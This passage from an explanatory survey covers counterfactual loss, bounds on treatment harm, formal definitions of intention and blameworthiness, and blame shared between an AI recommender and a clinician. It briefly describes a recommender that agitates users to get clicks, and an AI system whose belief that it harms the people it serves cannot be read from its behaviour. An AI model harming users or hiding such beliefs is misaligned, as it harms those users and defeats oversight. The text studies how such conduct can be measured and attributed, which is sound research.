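*Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2025) shows when a hospital can score its decisions by all of a patient's potential outcomes without assuming a coupling. If hidden factors don't affect who gets which treatment, the data determine the average loss if and only if the loss is additive, meaning a sum of terms that each involve the decision and only one potential outcome. The loss can also include a term of any form that is the same for every decision if the goal is only to compare decisions, since that term cancels out.

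With two treatments and two outcomes, additivity has a simple meaning. The losses for patients who always recover and never recover must add up to the same total as the losses for helped and harmed patients. Here are three possible losses for giving the drug in the 70/50 trial:

| Response type | Count harm only | Count harm and help equally | Count harm three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always recovers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
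| Never recovers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Helped | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Harmed | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Average loss | 0 to 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 to 0.4 |

Only the middle column is additive. The models of the trial differ by swaps in which one "always" patient and one "never" patient are replaced by one helped and one harmed patient. A swap leaves the average loss unchanged only if the two pairs have the same total loss. Any extra weight on harm makes these totals unequal, so the average loss differs between the models.

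With two treatments, additive losses always lead to the same choice as some ordinary loss, which depends only on the chosen treatment's outcome. With three or more, they may not. For example, a hospital could penalise surgery whenever a pill would have cured the patient. The average penalty depends only on the pill's cure rate, which a trial can measure. But the choice between surgery and waiting then depends on how well the pill works, which can't happen with an ordinary loss.

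If the hospital wants to know what fraction of people a treatment harms, it can only get bounds. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) derives the tightest bounds possible from data that include people's characteristics. It also gives a way to estimate them. The estimated bounds remain valid even when much of the underlying pattern in the data is estimated wrongly, though they may be wider than necessary.

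The earlier treatment raises recovery from 12% to 60% in one half of the population and lowers it from 24% to 12% in the other. If the subgroups are ignored, the share of people harmed is between 0% and 18%. Analyzing the subgroups separately raises the lower limit to 6% and leaves the upper limit unchanged. The lower limit is above zero only because the average effect is negative in one subgroup. Kallus makes the same point, which Sawant and Stensrud cite in support of judging harm by average effects.

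### What an agent intends

Unlike harm, intention depends on what the agent thought would happen rather than on what would have happened. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) describes an agent by a probability distribution over causal models and their noise, plus a utility function. Roughly, the agent intends to affect a variable if the effect on that variable is its reason for acting. To test this, suppose the variable will take the value the action would have given it, whatever the agent does. If some alternative action would then serve the agent at least as well, the variable was the reason. When several variables matter together, the definition uses a minimal set of them. The agent intends a particular value if it considers that value possible and expects no other possible value to be better.

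We can apply this test to the recommender that shows polarising posts and gets a click rate of 44%. If each user's mood were guaranteed to be what it would have been after a polarising post, neutral posts would get 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 42% with independent noise. This is still below 44%, so changing moods is not a sufficient reason for the recommender's choice. By this definition, it intends the clicks but not the agitation.

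The 42% is a nested counterfactual. If a hidden trait linked a user's mood after a polarising post with her clicks after a neutral one, the figure could be anywhere from 10% to 80% without changing the result of any experiment. The verdict reverses if the figure is above 44%. Intention depends on the recommender's beliefs, so the relevant coupling is the one in its own model. We can't infer that coupling from the recommender's ordinary choices, because the recommender would show polarising posts either way.

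Blameworthiness is easier to determine from trial data. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure it by how much the agent believed an alternative would have lowered the chance of the bad outcome, with a reduction if the alternative was burdensome. A doctor who knew the results of the 70/50 trial and withheld the drug is blameworthy to degree 0.2 for a patient's failure to recover, before any reduction. This degree is the same in every model that fits the trial, even though the chance that the drug would have saved this patient ranges from 40% to 100% across those models.

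The parts of a responsibility judgment therefore depend on different models:

| Part of the judgment | Whose model matters | Can the coupling matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Blameworthiness | the agent's | no |
| Intention to affect a variable | the agent's | yes |
| Which value the agent intended | the agent's | no, once the intended variable is known |
| Whether the action caused the outcome | the world's | yes |

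Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, adapted the definition of intention to structural causal influence models and used it to infer intentions from behaviour. If an agent changes its action once an outcome is certain to happen anyway, that outcome was probably part of its reason for the original action. They tested this method on reinforcement learning agents and on language models, whose scenario an experimenter can change by rewriting the prompt. Those language models are now out of date, but the method still applies to newer ones.

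The method works best when the result of the original action would have been certain, because the experimenter can then guarantee that result with an ordinary intervention. If the result depended on chance, the definition requires the value it would have had in this particular case, and a new random draw may not match that value.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how much behaviour can reveal about an agent's beliefs, including an AI system's own estimate of the harm it would cause by choosing one action over a default. An observer can generally infer this estimate only approximately from the system's behaviour, so the system might act identically whether or not it believed it was harming some of the people it served.

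### Sharing blame among several agents

In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) began by dividing blame for a team's average performance among its members. Their methods compare the team's expected score with what it could have achieved if some members had followed better policies. One method, the Shapley value, averages each member's contribution over every order in which the members could improve. Blame calculated this way depends only on interventional probabilities, not on the noise model.

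Blame for one particular outcome is a separate problem, to which the same researchers applied actual causation in 2022. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) measures how much of an action's effect passes through other agents. In its sepsis simulation, an AI recommends treatments and a clinician can override them. The effect through the clinician is what would change if the clinician responded as though the AI had recommended something else, while everything else responded to the actual recommendation. A 2025 follow-up uses Shapley values to divide this kind of effect among the agents.

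To get a single answer from data, they assume noise monotonicity, meaning that a higher noise value never leads to a lower state, whatever the agents do. This is the ordered-interval model described earlier, and its answers depend on how the analyst orders the states.

A small example shows how far blame can move. Suppose half of patients recover under a hospital's usual care. If the AI had recommended a drug, 70% would have recovered, and if the clinician had kept patients in longer, 60% would have. One patient did not recover. Let U be uniform between 0 and 1, with recovery under usual care if U is below 0.5:

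| | Noise monotonicity | A rival model |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | U below 0.7 | U below 0.7 |
| Recovery with a longer stay | U below 0.6 | U of 0.4 or above |
| Chance that the AI could have saved this patient | 40% | 40% |
| Chance that the clinician could have | 20% | 100% |

Both models give the same recovery rate for each option, but the AI bears more of the blame under noise monotonicity, while the clinician bears more under the rival model. An inquiry that used only the first model would give a precise division of blame without mentioning that who bears more depends on an untested assumption.

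### Alternatives the agent did not have

A causal model can also imply that someone is responsible for not doing something they could not have done. *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals* (Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield, 2026) describes a human who is supposed to abort a process when an alarm sounds but has too little time to respond. Setting the "abort" variable to 1 in the model prevents the accident, which suggests that the human could have prevented it. The responsibility actually lies with whoever determined the response time.

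They keep the ordinary causal model but also specify which variables each agent controls, what the agent can observe, and what conditions and resources each action requires. An alternative counts only if the agent could have carried it out as a sequence of permitted steps with the resources it had. For instance, suppose pausing a system during an attack takes approval from three of five people. No one of them could have prevented the loss alone, but any three could have if the approval window was still open and each had the resources to act. If the window had closed, all five together could not have prevented the loss.

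This can settle a disagreement about alternatives in Beckers and colleagues' example of a self-driving car. The car avoids a stationary vehicle by steering into a fence, which injures its driver, Bob. Bob says the car should have alerted him so that he could swerve. But the crash was 8 seconds away, and the system's design assumes drivers need 10 seconds to react. Swerving was not an option for Bob if he needed that long, but it may have been if he could have reacted faster.

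Chakraborty and colleagues use deterministic models, so each feasible alternative has a known result. If a pause only made an attack more likely to fail, restricting the alternatives would not determine whether the pause would have stopped a particular attack.
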